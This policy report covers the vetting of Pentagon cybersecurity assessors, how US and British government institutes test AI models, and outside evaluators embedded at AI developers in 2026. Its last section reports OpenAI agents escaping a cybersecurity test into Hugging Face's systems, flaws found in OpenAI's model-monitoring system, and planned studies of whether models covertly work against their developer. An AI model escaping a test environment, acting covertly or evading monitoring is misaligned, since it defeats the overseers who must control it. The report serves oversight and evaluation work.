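The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) uses private firms to check the computer networks on which suppliers keep sensitive but unclassified government information. The firms' assessors go through a government background investigation but do not get a clearance. The Pentagon chose this lighter vetting because it wanted outside checks on tens of thousands of companies. That required far more verifiers than Huawei's centre in Banbury, which struggled to find a few dozen engineers who could pass Developed Vetting. In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended its plan to require CMMC checks widely from 10 November that year.

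### From self-assessment to outside assessment

About 200,000 companies supply the US Defense Department, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Many of them hold controlled unclassified information, such as engineering drawings for military parts. Since 2016 the department has required these contractors to meet 110 security requirements, but in 2019 its Inspector General found that they did not meet them consistently. The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020. It simplified the scheme in 2021, after small businesses in particular complained about the cost of outside assessments, and completed the main rule in October 2024.

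| Level | Information the company holds | Security requirements | Who assesses the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited private firm if the information is defence-related, otherwise the company itself, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

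The scheme's accreditation body, a nonprofit called the Cyber AB, had to meet the Level 2 requirements too. In a letter to the Pentagon, the Cyber AB (2026) admitted that its self-assessments had been less rigorous than the practice assessment it paid for and the government assessment that followed. It pointed out that security staff who report a fault to their managers may seem to be reporting their own failure. This problem is real, though the Cyber AB has a reason to stress it because it exists to accredit outside assessors.

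Level 2 assessors compare a company's policies, network diagrams, equipment lists and other evidence with 320 detailed objectives. The Cyber AB says they probably won't see any controlled information in most assessments. But they will learn how the company protects that information and where the protection is weak, knowledge a foreign intelligence service could use to break in.

### Vetting the firms and the assessors

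eCFR's *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* sets out the requirements for assessment firms. A new firm first undergoes a foreign ownership review, for which it submits the same disclosure form as a firm seeking a facility clearance. The Pentagon's CMMC office decides whether the result disqualifies the firm. Government assessors then test the firm's own network against the 110 requirements that the firm will apply to others. Once the Cyber AB authorises the firm, it can start work and has 27 months to comply with ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection organisations.

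Everyone at the firm who takes part in a Level 2 assessment must complete a Tier 3 investigation, the kind used for Confidential and Secret clearances. They fill in the same questionnaire as clearance applicants. A favourable result gives them national security eligibility but not access to classified information.

According to the eCFR, CMMC assessors, unlike applicants for a clearance, don't need a classified contract, because the Pentagon's CMMC office sponsors their investigations. The government can therefore vet private verifiers for unclassified work if it writes a rule allowing it. In this case, it was protecting its own information, which suppliers held on its behalf.

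The assessors must also have relevant experience, which the clearance process does not test. Under eCFR's *§ 170.11 CMMC Certified Assessor (CCA)*, an assessor must already be a certified professional, the scheme's junior grade, and have at least three years' experience in cybersecurity, one year in assessment or audit, and a recognised qualification. A lead assessor needs five years in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit.

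The rules restrict the assessor's devices more closely than the room she works in. She may examine evidence only on the company's own systems or on computers and online services that her firm provides and the government has assessed. She may not put any assessment information on a personal laptop or phone. She may not discuss what she learns about the company with anyone outside that assessment, unless the law requires it.

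The sections on firms and assessors do not mention citizenship. Anyone ineligible for a Tier 3 investigation must meet an equivalent standard, which the Pentagon sets for this scheme alone. Foreign nationals can rarely get access to classified information, so this alternative is presumably meant largely for them. It looks more generous than NASA's rules, which normally keep non-citizens out of high-risk positions, but much depends on what the Pentagon accepts as equivalent. The Cyber AB reports that people and companies from 30 countries have joined the scheme, but does not say how many are assessors rather than trainers or consultants.

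### Who pays the assessor

The company being assessed chooses and pays the assessment firm. This does not meet NASA's definition of financial independence, and a firm known for leniency could attract more customers.

Several rules reduce the risk of conflicts of interest in CMMC assessments. eCFR's *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body* bars anyone who has helped a company prepare for a CMMC assessment from assessing that company for three years. Without that rule, a consultant could sell a company its security plan and then certify that company. Members of the scheme must also disclose conflicts of interest in writing. Staff and directors who leave the accreditation body must stay out of the scheme's activities for a year.

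Each assessment team has at least two certified assessors, and a third who is not on the team reviews the quality of its work. Because the third assessor works for the same firm, the review is a better safeguard against carelessness than against a firm that wants to please its customers. The Cyber AB can investigate misconduct, and the Pentagon can look into a certificate that seems doubtful.

### Assessors, companies and prices

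The number of assessors grew quickly in the first months after the scheme entered defence contracts in November 2025. The December figures below come from GAO, the May figures from *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026), and the August figures from the Cyber AB.

| | December 2025 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised assessment firms | 92 | 103 | Over 110 |
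| Certified assessors | 633 | Not given | Over 1,100 |
| Certified professionals | 1,339 | Not given | Over 2,000 |

By August, the firms had certified about 2,000 companies since early 2025. Many more will need a certificate if the requirement returns. Smith (2026), in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*, puts the number at about 80,000. Payam Pourkhomami, an industry executive quoted by Host, put it at 100,000 and thought roughly 1 percent of them had succeeded by May.

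Cost estimates vary widely, partly because they cover different things. In 2021 the Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The Small Business Administration estimates the cost at $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2, DOD CIO Says More Work*. If the two groups of businesses are similar, about two-thirds of the cost would remain even without an outside assessor. The Cyber AB says that meeting the security requirements costs contractors far more than the assessment does.

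Information on waiting times is poorer. The experts Host interviewed complained of long waits and blamed a shortage of assessors, but neither GAO nor the Cyber AB gives a typical waiting time.

### The missed deadline

The original plan had four phases. Companies would assess themselves from November 2025, and the Pentagon would begin to require Level 2 certificates for applicable contracts on 10 November 2026. Level 3 would follow in 2027 and full implementation in 2028.

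The second phase did not begin on time. The Pentagon suspended it on 13 July 2026 and began a 60-day review, as MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reported. Officials said that the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Under a 3 September memo, contracting officers must remove requirements for outside assessments from existing contracts and from contracts still open to bids. Contractors must still meet the security requirements and assess themselves. The Pentagon says it will also carry out some assessments itself.

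The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the review had drawn more than 1,100 written responses, over half of which favoured pausing and reforming the scheme. She said that "Compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment records a company's position on one date. She also thought CMMC included too little on protecting production lines.

Contractors disagreed about the suspension. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products and services to the government, supported it. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued against loosening the standard.

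Small contractors told a House subcommittee on 18 November that the government marks too much information as controlled. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Lyndon Lattie's five-person company was quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessment and any repairs. Lattie wanted to keep the standard but apply it to less information. He said the Pentagon's own task force had concluded that clearer marking was the best way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a manufacturing company, said customers often tell her to share only what a subcontractor needs. She can't do this with an engineering drawing, because removing part of it may remove details the subcontractor needs to make the component. Need-to-know limits can similarly withhold details that verifiers need.

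The suspension was still in force at the time of the hearing. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes by the hearing.

Some companies still want certificates. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78.2 percent of respondents to a summer survey by the assessment company Redspin were continuing towards certification or already had it. Redspin has a commercial interest in that result. But large contractors can require certificates from their suppliers, and only 23.3 percent of the large contractors surveyed said they were relaxing their demands.

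The government can also sue contractors that make false claims about their security. Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) reported that the aerospace supplier ILC Dover and a related company agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million to settle such a case. ILC's former director of cybersecurity had brought the allegations. Without outside assessors, the government probably has to rely more on insiders to come forward, often after the information has been at risk for some time.

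### Were there enough assessors?

A Level 2 certificate lasts three years, so 80,000 companies would need about 26,700 assessments a year. Each of the 110 firms would have to complete about 240 a year, or nearly five a week. The 2,000 certificates issued over roughly nineteen months average about 1,260 a year, which is 11 or 12 per firm. At that rate, certifying every company once would take more than 60 years.

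The firms could probably have done more, however, because few contracts required a certificate yet. The number of assessors is a better guide to the scheme's capacity. Each assessment needs three, including the quality reviewer, so 1,100 assessors could form about 367 groups. The table shows how many assessments they could complete at three different speeds. It also shows the effect of the Cyber AB's proposal to let one lead assessor and one reviewer handle simple cases. For simplicity, the last column applies that change to every case.

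| Assessments per group each year | Yearly total with three assessors per job | Yearly total with two assessors per job |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,200 (8% of the need) | 3,300 (12%) |
| 25, or about one a fortnight | 9,200 (34%) | 13,800 (52%) |
| 50, or about one a week | 18,300 (69%) | 27,500 (103%) |

The recent rate is roughly six a year, based on the number of assessors in December 2025. The two faster rates are assumptions. The totals would be too high if many assessors work part-time, and too low if the reviewer spends much less time on each job than the others do.

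On these figures, the scheme could not have assessed every company at once in November 2026, but it did not have to, because the requirement would have spread gradually as the Pentagon awarded contracts. The Cyber AB expected to have enough firms and assessors by the end of 2028. The scheme gained about 58 assessors a month between December 2025 and August 2026, and at that pace it would have about 2,700 by the end of 2028. If they worked in teams of three and each team completed one assessment a fortnight, they could do about 22,500 a year, somewhat short of the need. Teams of two working at the same pace could do about 33,750. The Cyber AB's forecast is plausible only if assessors work much faster than they have so far.

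GAO criticised the Pentagon in March 2026 for having no documented plan in case there were too few assessors. Officials replied that they could waive the assessment requirement if serious problems arose. GAO thought that frequent waivers would leave the shortage in place and defeat the purpose of checking companies. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to identify and plan for such outside risks. Four months later, it suspended the requirement altogether.

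### How much of the shortage comes from vetting?

The Cyber AB blames vetting for part of the shortage. It says Tier 3 investigations take several months and have become a "bottleneck", and it wants the Pentagon to accept commercial background checks instead. It argues that contractors' own employees handle controlled information every day without a Tier 3 investigation. Assessors in FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, don't need one for low- and moderate-risk systems either.

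The argument about consistency is fair, although an assessor who visits many companies learns about more networks than an employee of one company does. The evidence that vetting causes much of the shortage is weaker. The Cyber AB does not say how many candidates are waiting, fail the investigation or give up, and the number of assessors grew by about 74 percent in eight months while the requirement was in force.

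A delay of a few months makes each new assessor start later, but it doesn't reduce the number who eventually qualify unless some drop out or the investigators can't keep up. If the investigation takes four months, then at 58 new assessors a month, removing it would have put about 230 more people to work by August, an increase of about a fifth. Reducing each team from three assessors to two would allow half again as many teams without recruiting anyone.

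Training and experience probably matter more than vetting in determining which certified professionals become certified assessors. In August, the scheme had over 2,000 professionals but only slightly more than half as many assessors. According to the eCFR, professionals must pass the same Tier 3 investigation as assessors, so those who have not become assessors probably lack the experience or qualification, or don't want the job.

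Approving firms also takes time. In December 2025, 14 firms were waiting for the government to assess their networks, and another 14 had passed but were waiting for the Cyber AB's authorisation. Approving all 28 would have increased the number of approved firms by 30 percent. The delay matters less if the waiting firms' assessors can work for approved firms, and the average number of assessors per firm rose from about seven to ten by August.

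Uncertain demand may well be the largest obstacle. According to the Cyber AB, firms and assessors had already waited through a three-year pause while the government wrote the rules. Contractors can charge some of their security costs to the government, but assessment firms generally can't, because they don't hold defence contracts. They have to recover these costs from customers, and the Pentagon has now removed those customers' main reason to hire them. The low recent rate of about six assessments per group each year also suggests that many assessors had time to spare. That is hard to reconcile with the long waits Host's experts described, unless many assessors work part-time or the waits were concentrated at a few popular firms.

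The suspension could make vetting a more serious constraint later. The Cyber AB warned that the industry would not survive another long break while the government rewrites the rules. If assessors leave for other work and the requirement is then restored, the Pentagon will have to investigate their replacements, and the first new teams will not be ready for several months.

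## Government testers of AI models

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests AI models, often before the developer releases them. Britain's is the AI Security Institute. The US one began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early in President Trump's second term, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Unlike the Pentagon's private cybersecurity assessors, the institutes' evaluators work for their governments, which can grant them security clearances and show them classified information. But private companies own the models, and neither institute can require a developer to provide one.

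### How the institutes get models

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US agreements in August 2024, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. These let the US AI Safety Institute test each company's major new models before and after release. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published their first joint evaluation, which covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

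*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that under the newer terms, government evaluators may test models before and after release, including in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can join them through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

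A released model normally refuses to help someone build a weapon or break into a bank, so an evaluator who asks for such help mostly learns how well the refusals work. With the refusals off, she can find out what the model is able to do, which is roughly what an attacker would get by bypassing them. She can do this without the model's weights by sending questions to an unguarded version that the developer runs on its own computers. This is called black-box access because she sees only the outputs. White-box access would let her examine the weights or the model's internal computations. The published descriptions of the US agreements do not say whether evaluators ever get white-box access.

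The British institute also depends on the developers' consent, as it has no direct regulatory powers. Several leading companies agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test new models before release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of CAISI, its US counterpart. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* later put the US budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one.

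The difference between the British institute and CAISI may show in their results. According to Transformer, the reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The comparison could be unfair to CAISI, because it may have found flaws that the US government preferred not to make public.

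In February 2025 CAISI also authorised Scale AI, a private company that mainly sells training data, to assess models on its behalf in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could have a model tested once and then decide whether to share the results with the government. This work does not obviously require government employees, let alone ones with security clearances.

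### Vetting the evaluators

The British institute vets most of its staff more lightly than Huawei's centre in Banbury did. In its job notices, it has required the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which is a pre-employment check of identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record, not a clearance. In its notices, the institute has also strongly preferred applicants who could pass a Counter-Terrorist Check, the level below Security Check. Departments usually expect about three years' residence in Britain for a Counter-Terrorist Check. If a post needs a higher clearance, the institute states this in the notice for that post.

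The same notices have encouraged applications from people who do not meet the civil service's usual nationality rules. The institute can therefore consider foreign machine-learning researchers for ordinary posts and reserve the higher clearances for staff who handle secret material.

CAISI's employees are federal civil servants, so hiring a non-citizen would normally require special legal authority, as at NASA. Employees who run classified tests also need clearances. The TRAINS Taskforce can reduce that burden by giving CAISI access to specialists in other agencies, many of whom presumably have clearances already. CAISI can also recruit from AI developers. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, used to lead a team at OpenAI. But a recruit from a developer may never have held a clearance, and would then have to wait for an investigation before doing classified work.

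### When the questions are secret

An evaluator testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon has to ask about the difficult steps and recognise a correct answer. A list of good questions would show an outsider which steps are difficult, and the answer key would reveal even more. Some of this information is Restricted Data, the special category for nuclear weapon design. An uncleared physicist could write questions from published textbooks, but might not be able to tell whether the model's answer to a harder question was a workable design or a convincing mistake.

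Test questions can reveal sensitive information. Suppose an intelligence agency knows of a software flaw that nobody else has found. The flaw would make an excellent cyber test, because the model cannot have read about it, but using it openly would reveal it. In biology, a question may point to the change that would make a pathogen more dangerous.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Anthropic placed a version of Claude in a Top Secret computing environment, where NNSA specialists could question it. Under the ordinary rules, Anthropic engineers without clearances could not see classified questions or the model's answers to them, even though they already knew the model.

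The agency then had to tell Anthropic enough to fix any problem without revealing the secrets behind it. It gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear technology from a harmless one. The list was sensitive but not classified, so engineers without security clearances could use it. Anthropic worked with the agency to build a classifier, a program that flags suspicious conversations. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier had been 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests. Neither Anthropic nor the agency published what the specialists had learned about Claude's knowledge of weapons, so the public cannot tell how serious the danger was to begin with.

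Secret test questions also affect where the model runs. If the NNSA had typed them into Anthropic's ordinary service, the company's servers would have stored nuclear secrets. Running the model in a government-approved environment protects the questions, but it puts a copy of a very valuable model on computers the developer does not fully control. In March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If such methods become reliable, the government and the developer may each have to reveal less to the other.

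Evaluators keep some questions secret simply because a model can learn the answers to a published test during training. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US center. The questions cover procedures that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale kept the data away from the models but published the overall scores. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67 percent correctly. Even when models recognised that a question might be dangerous, they usually answered it. To protect such a test, the owner needs trustworthy staff and well-guarded files, but not necessarily anyone with a clearance.

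### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order moved much of the authority over government testing from CAISI to the security agencies. Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations, and a voluntary framework for developers to submit models early.

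| Matter | What section 3 provides |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Those whose cyber capabilities reach a threshold set through the classified process |
| Agencies in charge | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting White House officials and the Commerce Department through NIST |
| Who decides that a model is covered | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
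| Length of access | Up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners |
| Place and type of access | Not stated |
| Protection for the developer | Requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure |
| Sharing of assessments | With AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Power to stop a release | None; the section authorises no licence, permit or compulsory clearance of models |

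The trusted partners are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get a model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The 30 days end when those partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

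The review covers only cyber capabilities, so nuclear and biological tests still depend on other arrangements, such as the CAISI agreements. The order sets no clearance level or citizenship rule for the evaluators, but it mentions insider risk, which gives a developer grounds to ask who will handle its model and how the government has vetted them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. Secure rooms and cleared staff lower that risk, but the government would still hold several competitors' secrets in one place.

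Developers may also feel less free to refuse than the order's wording implies. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to direct Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and that the company suspended access for all customers to avoid compliance problems. The directive rested on separate legal powers, but a developer would probably consider it when deciding whether to volunteer its next model. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out that the government can also use contracts and research funding as leverage.

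### The review since August

The White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Officials then met representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, but announced no agreements. They have not published the framework or said where the tests take place. Since the benchmark is classified, evaluators presumably have to run it on approved computers in secure rooms.

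Politico, as relayed by Campus Technology, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and sent joint comments. They wanted to keep running A/B tests, in which a developer compares two versions of a model during development, without government interference, and the White House agreed. The framework reportedly covers proprietary models with the most advanced cyber capabilities and leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. That exception may become harder to justify if open models catch up, although outsiders can test open models without the government's help.

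In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model to the process and called the review "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor a company has to release the results or even disclose that a review happened. Altman's remark shows that a company may discuss its review, but OpenAI's customers still do not know which tests the review included or how Astra performed.

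The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for the documents, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

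On 29 September Trump and several technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which each company will hire an outside auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and sets no common testing method. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what government testing was for if the largest companies were also setting up internal checks and hiring evaluators. One answer is that a private evaluator without clearances could not run the NSA's classified tests, though his question is harder to answer for unclassified work.

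### Results the public cannot check

The case for some secrecy is strong. Campus Technology notes that a detailed test of a model's hacking ability could help a criminal choose or improve a model. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the review's main use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, for attack and defence, and that the government would want to keep this knowledge private anyway. On this view, critics are wrong to treat the review as a safety certificate, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

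But the same article concedes that governments do not approve medicines or cars using secret methods, and that a wholly secret process does little to build public confidence. Five Democratic senators proposed a compromise on 3 August, asking for a public framework and unclassified answers to their questions, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal.

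Earlier cases suggest that this would be practical. The US Air Force publishes its rules for checking nuclear weapon software but not the test procedures, and Britain published its findings on Huawei's engineering for years. Similarly, the White House could probably name the agencies that test AI models, publish the rules for deciding which models they test, and list the ones they have tested, without revealing any test questions.

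CAISI used to provide some of this openness because, as a civilian agency, it could share findings with the public and other researchers. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also had it take down its announcement of the May agreements. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had not resumed publishing.

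### Dependence on the government of the day

In April the White House removed the US center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in July, in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had left after three months. The head of NIST has since also been the center's acting director.

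Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others reply that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. CAISI had lacked influence before. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export directive, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. More influence would be useful, but the public still would not know whether a worrying finding had reached the president unchanged.

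Like NASA's software analysts, the British institute depends on its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, which helps the institute get heard but ties it more closely to the people in power. Government evaluators can meet NASA's definition of independence from an AI developer and still be unable to contradict a minister.

The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency has the authority to catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centers, like the one the Aerospace Corporation runs for rockets. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and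 their agreements restrict outside work, so they would not depend on developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

This would probably catch more technical errors. It would protect less against political pressure, because the Defense Department would choose the centers and the NSA is part of that department. The extra step would also have to fit into a review that lasts at most 30 days, so the new assessors would probably need permanent teams who already know each developer's models, as Aerospace has for rockets.

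### Foreign and academic experts

A classified process leaves out most foreign experts and any academic without a clearance. RUSI objects that other countries, including close allies, cannot see the criteria the United States uses to decide who gets a powerful model first. Read literally, the June directive would have gone further and stopped the British institute's foreign staff from testing the two models, though the institute had been finding flaws in Anthropic's products.

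RUSI contrasts this with the European Union. The EU's AI Act, which is public, allows the AI Office to request information from developers, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. But developers are reluctant to give access to a body that also regulates them. They give models to the British and American institutes partly because those institutes cannot directly punish them.

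The US order leaves some room for outsiders because it lets agencies share assessments with researchers where appropriate. The NNSA's work with Anthropic suggests how outsiders could take part. Cleared specialists asked the secret questions and wrote an unclassified list for others to work from. Academic and foreign experts could test safeguards built from such a list, though they would have to trust the specialists that it was complete. They could also do the large part of AI evaluation that involves no state secrets.

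## Outside evaluators working inside AI developers in 2026

Private research groups also test AI models, and in 2026 some of their staff began working in the developers' offices. These embedded evaluators get access to internal systems, records or staff that outsiders normally lack. Huawei's engineers in Banbury also worked inside the company they were checking, but the British government vetted them and approved their yearly programme. AI developers have so far set most of the terms for private evaluators, including who may come in and what they may publish.

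### The terms for testing from outside

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models through external interfaces before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy institute GovAI. For such work, OpenAI offered evaluators an early version of a model, a version with fewer safeguards, or the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), depending on the test, according to the company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Where necessary, OpenAI also agreed not to retain data from the tests, which would suit an evaluator whose questions are sensitive.

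The evaluators signed nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI's published sample clauses define confidential information broadly enough to include the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work for OpenAI, and the terms of the agreement itself. Evaluators needed written approval before publishing. One clause ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. OpenAI offered to pay all its evaluators, though some declined. It said payment never depended on the results.

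A nondisclosure agreement helps a developer mostly after a leak, by letting it sue. OpenAI said its more sensitive forms of access also required strict security measures, but did not describe them. If evaluators work in the developer's building, the developer can watch what they do and control the computers they use.

### The first evaluators on site

The podcast host Robert Wiblin describes an early case in which a red-teamer, someone who plays the attacker in a security exercise, spent three weeks inside Anthropic. His work formed part of a report by METR, a nonprofit known for measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Three of Anthropic's competitors, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, also collaborated on the report.

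OpenAI ran its own pilot from 21 July to 11 August. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Both had an escort on site and used OpenAI-issued computers that "never left the premises". Huawei's centre similarly supervised new engineers, but only until their clearances came through, whereas OpenAI apparently escorted the researchers because they were visitors.

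The researchers found several flaws in OpenAI's system for monitoring its models. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. They would presumably need access again to do that, much as a corrected missile program needs another independent analysis.

METR staff also visited OpenAI because of a security breach. In July, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) escaped from a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two people from METR and one from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

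The investigators had too much material to read in the time they had, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report acknowledged that such agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". When there is this much to read, a short visit can limit an evaluator almost as much as being denied access to some of the files.

### The September pledges

In September Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators and give them the same level of access as employees. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The pledges did not settle what employee-level access would mean for outsiders.

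On 21 September, GovAI interpreted the commitments to mean employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. It argued that much of the risk from advanced AI depends on how developers use and govern their models internally, which a test of the finished product cannot show. It also thought that embedding could improve security. An evaluator who works on site can read sensitive records without the developer sending copies to another organisation's computers. Governments bring verifiers to secure rooms instead of sending them documents for the same reason.

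The paper recommended that developers begin immediately with three subjects: how they monitor AI agents used inside the company, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned, or behave as their developers intend. It also recommended continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate problems.

The next day OpenAI published four areas for outside evaluators to examine and seven principles for their work. The principles include time to fix the problems evaluators find before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In October, METR proposed how to assess the alignment of unreleased models. According to Mother Jones, METR said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to "what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That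 would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

METR's wording is more useful than "employee-like access" alone because it compares the evaluator with an employee who studies the same questions, a comparison both sides can check. Employees of a large company do not all have the same access, and someone in sales may see very little of the research.

### The agreements of 16 November

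OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The announcement includes protocols on the scope of the work, a secure on-site environment, disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and publication.

METR has the broadest freedom to choose its questions. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that METR will set its own priorities within the limits of that run and the agreed access. METR can question versions of the model saved at different points in the run, and read transcripts and monitoring records. A second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, was still under discussion, according to Infobae's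 *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

The arrangement with Goodfire is the least like independent verification. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will use its own software to monitor OpenAI's training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Huawei's engineers similarly helped the company repair its products, but they also reported to the phone operators and the British government.

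Apollo and Transluce have published more detailed terms. Apollo, a research group, will study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess the tests that OpenAI runs after training to detect problems such as deception.

| Matter | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
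| Staff | Six people | "Members of our team"; number not given |
| Material | Relevant code, training data, records of training runs and intermediate versions of models | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Limits | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI may withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property | OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access |
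| Unfavourable information | OpenAI has agreed not to withhold it for that reason alone | Transluce's published terms contain no such promise |
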